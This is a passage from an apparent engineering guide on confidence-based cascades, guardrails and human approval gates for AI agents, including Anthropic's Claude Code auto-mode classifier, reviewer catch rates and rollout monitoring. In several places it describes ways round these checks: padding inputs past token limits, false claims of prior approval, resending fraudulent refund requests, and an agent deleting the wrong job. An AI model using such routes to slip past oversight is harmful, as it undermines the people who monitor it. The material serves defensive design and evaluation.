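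The lower figure is often more realistic, because cases that confuse one model tend to be hard for others too. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 Astra got 90.0% of 4,850 judgments right. With a threshold of 0.9, Jev accepted 3,744 of them and was right on 94.7% of those. If GPT-6 Astra had also got 90.0% of the other 1,106 right, the combined accuracy would have been 93.6%. It got only 75.0% of them right, so the combined accuracy was 90.2%. A team therefore has to measure the stronger model's accuracy on the escalated cases.

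The formula also shows what a cascade gains over each model alone:

- **Over the stronger model:** a × (decision model's accuracy − stronger model's accuracy), both on the accepted cases. Here that is 0.772 × (94.7 − 94.4), or 0.2 points.
- **Over the decision model:** (1 − a) × (stronger model's accuracy − decision model's accuracy), both on the escalated cases. Here that is 0.228 × (75.0 − 67.7), or 1.7 points.

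So a cascade can be more accurate than the stronger model only if the decision model does better than the stronger model on the cases it keeps. This is rare when the stronger model really is stronger. The usual benefit is a lower cost at about the same accuracy. In this example, the cost falls to 33% of GPT-6's fee.

Rafe and Das show that a team can calculate a cascade's accuracy from the two models' recorded answers, without running it. A cascade is unlikely to help in their workflow tests, where Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning was no more accurate than Jev and cost far more. Escalating to Qwen would be worthwhile only if it were clearly more accurate on the cases where Jev's answer is doubtful, and its higher price is not evidence that it is.

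### Cascades that kept the stronger model's accuracy

*JEV-as-a-Judge* has the most careful tests of a cascade with a decision model. The task was to pick the better of two responses. Jev saw each pair in both orders, the program averaged the probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra judged the pairs whose average fell below a threshold. For the first two rows of the table, the researchers used 96 other pairs to choose a threshold of 0.9. For the last two rows, which were new workloads, they chose each threshold using 100 pairs from that workload and wrote down the whole procedure before calling any model.

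| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, general preferences (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, difficult correctness (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, correctness (400 new pairs) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, responses from another model (170 new pairs) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

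The saving depends on how many cases Jev can handle without escalating. On general preferences, the cascade cost about a quarter as much as GPT-6 and was slightly more accurate. On the last workload, where Jev was wrong on 29% of pairs, the cascade escalated almost every pair and saved only 9%.

The first two rows are simulations from stored answers. The researchers then ran the cascade live on 510 of the same pairs, where it scored 92.5% at 57% of GPT-6's fee, while GPT-6 alone scored 93.1%. The interval for the difference ran from 2.0 points worse to 0.6 points better. The cascade's median time per pair was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone, but its slowest 5% of pairs took at least 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49. Pairs sent on to GPT-6 took a median of 2.50 seconds because they had to wait for both models. A service with a strict time limit gains little from a lower median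 if the slow cases still miss the limit.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found similar results with a newer version of Jev and with Perplexity's model, each passing its doubtful cases to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers the response that follows the instructions, the two cascades reached 90.7% and 91.7% accuracy while escalating 10% and 17% of cases. Opus alone reached 91.7%. On JudgeBench, they escalated 60% and 41% of cases and still fell 2 to 3 points short of Opus. A cascade works better when the first model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC for this separation was 0.71 to 0.90 for these two models and 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B, so a cascade that starts with Kev-4B is worse at choosing which cases to escalate.

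Results for labelling were similar. Tang and Zheng report that the cascades in Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science study performed as well as the language model alone, at 27% to 56% of its cost.

A stronger model can also help by writing a reference answer instead of judging the doubtful cases itself. In another of Subramanian's tests, the task was to find a correct answer among 16 responses to the same prompt. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer, and Jev checked each response against it. This picked a correct response for 90.8% of prompts, about as often as GPT-5.6 did when it reasoned about the responses itself (91.2%), and cost $0.0051 per prompt instead of $0.0827. The method suits gates that judge many texts against the same question, because the cost of one reference answer is spread across all the texts.

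### When both models make the same errors

Escalation can correct an error only if the stronger model gets that case right. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, so escalation could have corrected most of Jev's errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much less to gain. They had Jev and three inexpensive language models grade essays, dialogues and chatbot answers against written criteria, and compared the grades with human ones. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded material, 84 in all. Of the language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. About 50% would have matched if the models' errors had been independent. For more expensive models from the same three vendors, 95% of verdicts matched.

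A cascade keeps the first model's most confident answers, so it doesn't send these errors to the stronger model. Raising the threshold enough to escalate them would have changed almost none of the results. When the researchers chose the threshold on separate cases, cascades that started with Jev gained at most 1.5 points over the best single judge across nine sets of material, and did worse than that judge on six. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

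Some of the shared errors may not be real errors. Of the 72 confident errors on material that several people had graded, 62 were on cases where the graders disagreed. The models may also have lacked conventions that the graders knew, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top grade. A team can supply a missing convention by improving its definitions, but not by switching to a stronger model. So if both models confidently disagree with the labels in the same way, the team should reread its definitions before paying for a more expensive model.

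Perplexity's model showed the same pattern more weakly: 86.5% of verdicts repeated its confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. A second reason its cascades gained little is that it was already the best single judge on most of the material. On the essays, it was far more accurate than the language models. Gemini, the best of them, was right on only 9.4% of the essay cases that Perplexity's model got wrong.

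Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the kind of question they used. Many JudgeBench pairs depend on a mathematical or logical result that GPT-6 can work out and Jev can't. Grading an essay for style doesn't involve working out such a result. The reasoning test in the previous section can therefore show in advance whether escalation is worth trying.

### An ordinary language model as the first stage

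A cascade can use an inexpensive language model instead of a decision model to answer first and pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. A fair test of a decision model in a cascade has to include this alternative. Tang and Zheng found that only one of the five early studies that should have made this comparison did.

That study, by Wu and Lim, tested control of an AI agent. The cascade with Jev did better on their own benchmark. On τ²-bench, an external test for agents that use tools, the Jev cascade scored 0.850 and cost $0.057, while the cascade with a cheap language model scored 0.917 and cost $0.041. Each cascade ran only once, and the difference in score could be due to chance. Wu and Lim withdrew their claim that the Jev cascade was superior.

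*JEV-as-a-Judge* suggests the opposite for judging. With GPT-4.1 mini in Jev's place, the cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6, but it cost 62% as much as GPT-6 on RewardBench and 98% as much on JudgeBench, because GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was seldom high enough to avoid passing a case on. Gemini 3 Flash passed on fewer cases, but the cascade then lost 4.4 points on JudgeBench. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers made it after they knew the main results. Neither study settles which kind of model should go first on another team's question.

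### Rules that predict whether escalation will help

The simplest improvement is to calibrate the first model before choosing the threshold. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models from four families on ten benchmarks. Their calibration errors ranged from 6% to 28%, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought most of them below 2.5%. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one then came within one point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to model size, the cascade sent about 20% of inputs to the larger guard.

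Calibration makes a threshold mean the same thing on different guards, which is useful when a program runs several. It doesn't show whether the larger guard would do any better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, address this by predicting the benefit of escalation directly. They define the value of escalating a case as

value = (stronger model's probability for the right answer) − (first model's probability for the right answer)

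Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the right answer in each of two cases. If the stronger model assigns it 0.95 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, the value of escalating is +0.40 in the first and −0.45 in the second. A threshold on the first model's confidence treats both cases the same, even though escalating improves the first result and makes the second worse.

The program can't calculate the value of escalating a case while it is running, because it doesn't know the right answer. Pona and colleagues therefore ran both models on labelled cases and trained a small additional model to predict the value. They tested this on requests that might lead to serious harm, using a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as the first stage and Gemma-3-27B as the stronger model. With at most 35% of cases escalated, their method was 2.8 percentage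 points more accurate than an earlier one that escalates the most uncertain cases. For example, it caught a question about damaging someone's car that the classifier had confidently rated harmless.

The gain was larger, at 6.6 points, when the second model was weaker overall than the classifier. The earlier method always uses its full quota of escalations, but the new rule stopped after escalating about 35% of cases, even when allowed more, because further escalations would have made the results worse.

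The method can also use the Learn-then-Test procedure described earlier to guarantee either a limit on the share of cases escalated or a minimum accuracy. To limit escalation, it accepts only thresholds for which the calibration cases give 90% confidence that the average share escalated will stay below the limit. When the limit was 30%, the share escalated exceeded it in 3% to 4% of 500 random splits of the data, below the 10% allowed.

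Guaranteeing accuracy requires escalating more cases. Pona and colleagues set a target of at least 80% accuracy, again with 90% confidence. The procedure missed this target in 5.6% of trials, while simply choosing a threshold that met the target on the calibration cases missed it in 43.6%. However, the guaranteed version escalated 45% of cases, compared with 21% for the simpler method, and found no acceptable threshold in a third of the trials.

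A sudden increase in requests unlike the calibration cases can still exceed the budget, so the program also needs a fixed limit on calls and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit. Hosted models such as Jev don't expose their internal activations, so a team using one could instead train the additional model on text embeddings and the returned probabilities, but Pona and colleagues did not test this.

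### Testing the cascade

A threshold that works with one stronger model can fail with another. When the *JEV-as-a-Judge* researchers replaced GPT-6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 96 pairs led them to a threshold of 0.7. On new JudgeBench pairs, that cascade escalated only 28.5% of cases and was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs had come from JudgeBench. A team should therefore test each combination of models on each kind of traffic:

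1. Label about 100 cases from the intended workload and run both models on all of them. For each case, record +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose the lowest threshold for which the average minus 1.645 × s/√n is at least −0.02, where s is the standard deviation of these values and n is the number of cases. If no threshold passes, escalate everything.
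3. Freeze the threshold, the wording and both model versions.
4. Run both models on new labelled cases, including the ones the cascade would accept. Without the stronger model's answers on accepted cases, the team can't tell what the cascade lost there.
5. Compare the cascade with each model alone, with a cascade that starts with a cheap language model, and with random escalation of the same number of cases.

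The rule in step 2 is strict. If the cascade loses two of 100 cases and gains none, the average is −0.02 but the lower limit is −0.043, so the threshold fails. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports simulations that support this strictness. Thresholds chosen by the average alone lost more than two points on other pairs in 40% to 50% of draws. The stricter rule reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels, and to 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench each had their own threshold.

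You can calculate the expected accuracy of random escalation without an extra run. If a share e of cases is escalated, it is (1 − e) × the decision model's overall accuracy + e × the stronger model's overall accuracy. For the 4,850 judgments, that is 0.772 × 88.5 + 0.228 × 90.0, or 88.9%, compared with 90.2% for the cascade. If a cascade does no better than random escalation, the decision model's confidence is no better than chance at identifying the cases that the stronger model can fix. This was in effect the case for free-form answers without a reference text, where Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498 and no threshold could have helped.

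As with a single model, the team should count fail-open errors separately from other errors. In a cascade, it should keep one count for accepted cases and another for escalated cases, because an attack that the decision model confidently accepts never reaches the stronger model.

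## Deciding when a person must approve an action

An approval gate passes doubtful cases to a person, not to a stronger model as a cascade does. Unlike a content filter, it judges a proposed action instead of a text. The right decision depends on the action's consequences, and the text it reads may not include all the facts needed to predict them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the permission checks in the company's coding agent, describes a case where a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A delete command like this doesn't look suspicious. To tell whether it is right, the program has to look up who owns the job in the cluster's records. If the agent picked the wrong job, someone could permanently lose work.

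The program should therefore collect the relevant facts and add them to the model's input. For a refund, these include the order record and any earlier refunds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company later made this change to its own gate. The gate now checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code, and which unsaved changes exist before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

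### Fixed rules before the model

The earlier rule that large refunds always go to a person, however confident the model is, can be extended to other serious actions. A team can write such rules in ordinary code and let the model decide only among the remaining actions. For a customer-support agent, the rules might look like this:

| Proposed action | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | runs it without a check |
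| Refund up to $100 | asks the decision model, then pays or sends it to an employee |
| Refund above $100 | always sends it to an employee |
| Close a customer's account | always sends it to an employee |
| Send card details to an outside address | always refuses |

A team can sort its own actions by rating the worst plausible result of each. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it reviewed past sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

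*Classify, then authorize*, a programming lesson from the web-hosting company Vercel, shows why a confident model should not override a rule that requires approval. An ordinary language model reads requests for changes to a software library and returns a type, a risk level and a confidence. Code then decides what happens next, and it always requires an approved specification for changes to the public API, the part of the library that other people's programs use.

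Vercel's lesson then has the reader add a shortcut that lets any request with a confidence above 0.95 skip approval. "Add delivery priority" is plainly a change to the public API, so the model can classify it correctly with high confidence, and the shortcut then lets it through without approval. The confidence score applies only to the classification, so a high score is no reason to allow the request.

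Vercel's rule still depends on the model's label. If the model labels an API change "documentation" and rates its risk as low, the request skips approval. Where possible, a rule should use something the program can check without the model, such as whether the change touches the files that define the API. A team can also limit what the agent can do. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the company Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions and checks their tool calls in a separate layer before Anthropic's classifier sees them.

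### Splitting one vague question

"Is this command safe?" is hard to answer because it combines several questions. For a command that might delete files, a team could ask four narrower ones:

- Does the command delete or overwrite data? (decision model)
- Did the user ask for this particular deletion? (decision model)
- Are all the affected files inside the project? (program)
- Does every affected file have a saved copy? (program)

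Code then combines the answers. It could run the command if the probability of deletion is below 0.05, or if all the files are inside the project and have saved copies. Otherwise, it could run the command only if the probability that the user asked for the deletion is at least 0.95, and send everything else to a person. The team can test each answer separately, and the person can see which condition failed.

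The main evidence for splitting a question into narrower ones is one engineer's test on 130 hand-built shell commands, mentioned earlier. Splitting cut Jev's false positive rate from 14.5% to 1.8%. If the engineer ran each command once, these percentages fit only a drop from 8 false positives to 1 among 55 harmless commands, or from 16 to 2 among 110. With 1 false positive in 55, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Tech Trenches doesn't report how many harmful commands Jev missed, so the split questions may also have let more of them through.

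Tang and Zheng note that nobody has systematically measured how errors build up when a program splits a decision into several questions. If five questions each raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless commands, and any one alarm stops the command, the program will stop up to 10% of harmless commands. If two questions each detect 90% of harmful commands, and the program stops a command only when both detect a problem, it may catch only 81%. The team therefore has to choose the thresholds by counting errors in the program's final action.

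*aegish* tests ordinary language models on a larger set of shell commands, 676 harmful and 496 harmless. It describes a prototype shell that applies fixed checks before a model answers "allow", "warn" or "block". Nine models accepted 96.8% to 100% of the harmless commands, but the test counts "warn" as accepting, so a model with a perfect score could still give users many needless warnings.

When a gate chooses a wrong action, the team needs to know whether the model misread the facts or drew the wrong conclusion from them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a test that gives the model the same input twice, once to choose the next action and once to answer factual questions, such as whether the rules permit a certain action. If the model correctly answers that an action is forbidden but chooses it anyway, the program can use that answer to apply the rule in code. If the factual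 answer is wrong, the team needs to revise the input or the question.

### Deciding whether to act

Deciding whether to act is harder for models than choosing among actions. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Jev chose the right function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions from a public benchmark. It was right in only 52 of 100 cases when it had to decide whether to call any function at all. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a threshold of 0.7 would not reliably stop them.

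A second experiment in the same study used 1,440 decisions with 10 to 50 possible actions. Jev made no errors in the 720 decisions about ordinary tool choice, looking up information and following a workflow. Of its 208 errors, 192 came from decisions about whether an action was too risky or whether to ask for clarification first. A gate that handles mostly easy decisions can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable on the decisions that need approval.

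Accuracy also doesn't measure the consequences of errors. In one test, Jev made matched decisions in which one tempting wrong option was either an irreversible action or a request for more information. Its accuracy was 83.3% with the irreversible option and 84.2% with the request. But it wrongly took an irreversible action in 10.0% of decisions in the first version, compared with 1.7% in the second. A team can reduce this risk by leaving irreversible actions off the list of options until the program has confirmed that their conditions are met.

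*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool and its confidence in its final answer can be wrong in opposite directions, so a single calibration won't correct both.

A model can also learn "defer" as one of its answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small model to answer yes, no or "TBD", meaning too little evidence for either. It was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases and did worst on "TBD". The thresholds are set outside the model, so a team can send more cases to a person during a risky period without retraining the model.

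A gate's logs show what happened after the actions that ran, but not what would have happened if the others had run. To fill this gap, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) ran every allowed action at 1,036 decision points in a test environment. The researchers scored the 3,115 results on task completion, cost and irreversible errors, and trained a controller to choose between acting, gathering information and asking a person. The controller raised one agent's overall score by up to 0.0575. A team with a safe copy of its system can use this method to find out how many of the actions its gate stopped were harmless.

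### A working example: auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started by default in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most requests for approval. Fixed rules first allow some actions without a check, namely tools that only read files and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode also suspends any user setting that would allow arbitrary code to run.

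The classifier has two stages, both using the language model Sonnet 4.6. The fast stage is instructed to block when in doubt and answers with a single token, yes or no. If it blocks the action, the second stage processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. Unlike the cascades described earlier, this one escalates based on the model's answer rather than its confidence. The reasoning stage can release an action that the fast stage blocked, but it does not review actions that the fast stage allowed.

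Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions the fast stage had caught. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful. Adding the reasoning stage would avoid about 810 false alarms and let about two more harmful actions through. The reasoning stage is worth adding if a harmful action does less damage than about 390 false alarms. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, because there were only 52 real cases.

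In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Jev has a similar weakness. In a test described by Tech Trenches, a sentence claiming that a support lead had already made the decision changed Jev's routing 65% of the time, while its confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.62. A gate for serious actions should therefore look up approvals in a record that only the program can write to.

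Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps most hostile text out of the input. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the real dangerous cases. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Without the tool results, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

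When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way, so a false alarm typically causes one retry. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends the session.

### Reviewers as part of the gate

Sending an action to a person prevents harm only if that person notices the problem. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The gate flags 500, including 18 of the harmful ones, and reviewers stop 80% of the harmful actions they see. They stop 14.4 on average and approve 3.6. Together with the two that the gate missed, 5.6 harmful actions still happen. In general, with H harmful actions, a gate that flags a share g of them and reviewers who stop a share r of those,

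harmful actions that happen = H × (1 − g × r)

The gate flags 90% of harmful actions and reviewers catch 80% of those, so together they stop 72%. Flagging more actions can let more harmful ones through. Suppose lowering the gate's threshold makes it flag 2,000 actions, including all 20 harmful ones. If the extra work lowers the reviewers' catch rate to 60%, eight harmful actions get through instead of 5.6. At one minute each, the reviews also take 33 hours instead of eight.

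An Anthropic experiment suggests that real catch rates can be far below 80%. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

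Auto mode blocked 937 commands, of which testers approved 800 and rejected 137. Testers rejected only 6 commands that auto mode allowed. If auto mode had passed its blocked commands to these testers and followed their decisions, it would have stopped only those 137, or 13%. Reviewers who see only flagged actions would probably be more careful, but the calculation shows how many of a strong gate's blocks a tired person can overturn when they have the final decision.

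Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product that did better. The testers had little to lose, since they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and people protecting their own data may catch more. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that it would be unwise to assume a high catch rate without measuring it.

The company also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many users approve them without reading them. The figure alone is weak evidence of this. In the worked example, 482 of the 500 flagged actions are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve 96.4%.

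Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the sessions date from before auto mode became the default, so users had chosen it themselves and may have used it for different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

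Reviewers can also rely too much on the model's output, which psychologists call automation bias. If the screen shows "low risk, 0.93" beside a payment, an employee may stop looking for problems. Anthropic's experiment tested ordinary permission requests, so it didn't measure this effect. Showing the amount, the recipient and the failed condition gives the reviewer something to check. The team can also hide the model's probability until the reviewer has decided.

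Reviewers may pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this difference must come from taste, since users can reject a plan that is harmless but poor. Still, reviewers would face fewer small decisions if they approved a plan once and the program enforced the plan's limits.

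### Testing the gate and reviewers together

A team can measure the whole system by planting harmful actions in ordinary work:

1. **Make the planted actions safe.** The program must never run them, even if everyone approves. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen changed.
2. **Put them in before the gate.** Actions planted directly in the review queue would leave out everything the gate misses. Record separately whether the gate flagged each one and whether the reviewer stopped it.
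3. **Use realistic cases and keep them rare.** Include actions that go slightly beyond the user's request, such as a refund to a different account. If reviewers see a planted action every few minutes, they will be more alert than usual.
4. **Spread them over the working day.** Compare the catch rate early in a shift with the rate after 50 or 100 reviews.
5. **Test the effect of the model's advice.** Show the model's probability for a random half of the planted cases, including some in which it wrongly indicates low risk. Compare the catch rates.
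6. **Check the rejections too.** Have a second person review a sample of real actions that reviewers stopped, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted case.

The team should report the result with a confidence interval. If reviewers stop 24 of 30 planted actions, their true catch rate could be from about 63% to 90%. The team should tell reviewers in advance that it plants cases, without saying when, and use the results to adjust the workload and the screen, not to punish individuals.

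Tang and Zheng recommend that teams report a review budget, the number of cases people will have to check, for any gate that sends cases to people. The budget can vary widely between questions. In the crash-report study, people had to check 0.8% of the flagged records to reach 90% precision over all questions together, but up to 72% for a single question. If reviewers' catch rate falls as the queue grows, the team should set the budget at the number of reviews people can do well, then choose the threshold to fit it. If too many harmful actions still get through, the team should remove the agent's ability to take those actions until the gate improves.

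## Running the gate and watching it in use

A gate can pass every test on stored cases and still fail in use, because real requests keep changing and the model's service sometimes doesn't respond. A team can limit the damage by gradually giving the gate control of real decisions, and by deciding beforehand what to watch and when to turn the gate off.

### Releasing the gate in stages

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the program sends real requests to the new gate and logs its answers, but keeps acting on decisions from the existing process. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) explains that this stage is needed because it is easy to check that a new system will make a decision, but much harder to know whether the decision will be good. Some teams worry so much about bad decisions that they never release anything.

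The team then compares the gate with the current process. Suppose a new router and the old keyword rules agree on 4,700 of 5,000 messages. People label the other 300, and the router was right on 210, the rules on 60 and neither on 30. The router therefore gets 150 more messages right, a gain of 3 percentage points. To estimate the router's total error rate, the team also has to label a random sample of the 4,700, because both systems can make the same mistake. If 2% of the sample is wrong, the router makes about 94 errors in the 4,700 and 90 in the other 300, a total error rate of about 3.7%.

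Shadow mode doesn't test the code that carries out the decisions. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated workflows, recommends four steps: only report results, preview the proposed changes, make them on a safe copy, and then make them in the real system. The preview is usually enough if the main risk is a poor decision. The safe copy tests whether the program carries out a good decision correctly, for example by paying an approved refund only once.

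Next, the team lets the gate act where an error does little harm and someone can undo it. A router can start with one internal mailbox, a guardrail can flag posts before it blocks any, and an approval gate can start with refunds under $20. If the gate works well there, the team extends it to larger amounts, more products or more of the traffic.

Before each step, the team should write down which results would allow the next step and which would send the gate back to the previous one. *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a company that rolled out a fraud-detection model without checking its performance on separate groups of cases. Rare groups, such as customers in one country, need enough cases of their own before the gate acts on them.

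### When the model doesn't answer

The program needs a rule for requests that get no answer. The right rule depends on what the gate controls:

| Gate | Timeout or service error | Input too long |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Block or hold the content if a miss does serious harm. Otherwise allow it and check it later. | Split it and check every piece |
| Router | Send the request to a general queue that a person sorts | Use the same queue |
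| Approval gate | Hold the action for a person, and cancel it if nobody approves it | Send the full text to a person |

Cloudflare's Guardrails product uses the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. If the classifier doesn't respond, Guardrails blocks the request when the customer has set at least one category of harm to "block", a rule Cloudflare already had in February 2025. If the customer has only set categories to "flag", the request goes ahead unchecked, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* (last updated 27 August 2026). A team that switches from "flag" to "block" therefore also changes what happens in an outage. For a service with a million messages a day, a ten-minute outage would let about 7,000 messages through unchecked with "flag" and stop them with "block".

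A guardrail can also flag a reply without blocking it. When a chatbot streams its reply word by word through Cloudflare's REST API, the guardrail checks the reply and logs the result, but the user still receives the whole reply. The log would show a detection, so a team should test what reaches the user as well as what the log contains.

Only some errors go away when the program resends the request. Triton AI's *Errors and retries*, the documentation of a university's language-model service, advises developers to correct an invalid request, wait when they have reached a usage limit, and retry a limited number of times when the server fails. An over-long input will fail on every retry unless the program shortens it, according to Glean's *token limit exceeded*. The program should therefore count the tokens before it sends the input. If long inputs skip the guardrail, an attacker can get past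 it by adding filler.

The time limit also affects how many requests need the fallback rule. If 1% of answers take longer than the limit, a service with a million requests a day has to handle 10,000 of them some other way. It could send them to a second model, but the developer's guide *Cloudflare AI Gateway* warns that a fallback model can behave differently even when the request succeeds. The second model therefore needs its own tests, correction and threshold.

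### Identical requests and new versions

Hosted models can give different answers to identical requests. In one study, Jev changed 4 of 510 labels. Tang and Zheng report that in another study, by Sun and colleagues, at most 1.33% of decisions on 300 questions differed between two identical runs. At Jev's rate, about 800 of 100,000 daily decisions would change if the program sent the same requests again.

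Identical runs seem to give different labels mostly when scores are near the threshold. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) used Jev to check automated software workflows for signs of poor design, on 1,710 pairs of a workflow and a definition. Three identical runs gave the same label for 97.13% of the pairs. Each of the other 49 pairs had at least one score between 0.4 and 0.6, where the threshold was 0.5. A majority vote over the three runs tripled the number of calls without improving the result (79.64%, compared with 79.69% for the first run alone).

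Subramanian sent 50 pairs of responses to Jev 1.14 twice. The preferred response never changed, but its probability moved by 0.014 on average and by up to 0.070. With a threshold of 0.90, a case at 0.88 could pass on a second attempt. Agreement can also be much lower than these studies suggest. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), agreement was 84.9% for Jev 1.13 and 83.6% for Jev 1.14 over eight identical requests, and 42.1% to 83.0% for six ordinary language models.

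Someone with a fraudulent refund request can exploit this variation by sending the same request repeatedly. The program can prevent this by storing its first decision and reusing it for identical requests, but a slightly edited request would still get a new decision.

A new model version can change far more answers than repeating a request on the same version does. Jev 1.14 was available by 27 October, six weeks after Jev's first release. TypeSafe AI's announcement post, *Jev*, also describes experimental features, such as image input and longer context, that are available through "danger zone" settings. The company warns that it can't vouch for these features in production. Operators should leave them off and request an exact model version where the service allows it. Cloudflare says it may update the model behind Guardrails, so its customers can't assume that the model they tested will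 stay in place.

After any change to the model, the wording or the options, the team should rerun a fixed set of labelled cases. The set should include ordinary requests, cases near the threshold, inputs that fit no label and known attacks. Suppose rerunning 500 cases with nothing changed alters 5 actions, and a new version alters 40. The team should read those 40 cases even if accuracy is the same, then recheck the calibration and the threshold. If the service doesn't let the team fix an exact model version, the team can run the set every day. With Jev, 500 cases of 500 tokens each cost about one cent.

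### What the gate's own numbers can show

The program should log how the probabilities are distributed, for example the share of answers below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.9, and above 0.9. It should also log the escalation rate, how often the model chooses each option, and how many requests time out or exceed the input limit. The team can calculate these numbers without labels, so it can check them every day.

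If a gate usually escalates 8% of 2,000 daily requests, the daily rate will typically vary between 6.8% and 9.2% by chance alone. A jump to 12% needs an explanation, such as a new product or a change in the service. Comparing each day with the same day of earlier weeks avoids false alarms from weekend traffic.

A steady escalation rate doesn't prove that the gate still works. The detectors that Biswas tested gave hidden attacks a very low probability of being attacks, so a rise in such attacks would not have sent more cases to a person. A falling rate can be a bad sign if the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

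### Labelling a sample of the accepted cases

People usually see only the cases the gate escalates, so they never see its confident errors. In the study of software workflows, Jev's first-run answer was wrong on 49.0% of the pairs whose label later changed and on 17.6% of the stable pairs. But there were far more stable pairs, and they contained about 292 of its 316 errors, so a team that reviewed only the unstable pairs would have missed 92% of the errors.

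The team therefore has to label a random sample of the cases the gate decided by itself. If one in 1,000 accepted cases is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n labels is

1 − 0.999^n

| Labels | Chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

At 30 seconds each, 3,000 labels take 25 hours, or under an hour a day if the team spreads them over a month. A sudden problem shows up before the month ends. If the error rate rises to 1%, a daily sample of 100 has a 63% chance of turning up at least one error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

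One error in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16%, so it gives only a rough estimate. The team can still set a limit on the number of errors in advance. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain eight or more errors only about 1% of the time, so eight errors are strong evidence that the gate has got worse.

A guardrail needs separate samples of allowed and blocked requests. Customers may complain about a wrong block, but an attacker won't report a successful attack. If some allowed requests could do much more harm than others, such as large payments, the team can label a larger share of those riskier requests and weight the results to match the actual mix of requests.

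### What to do about each signal

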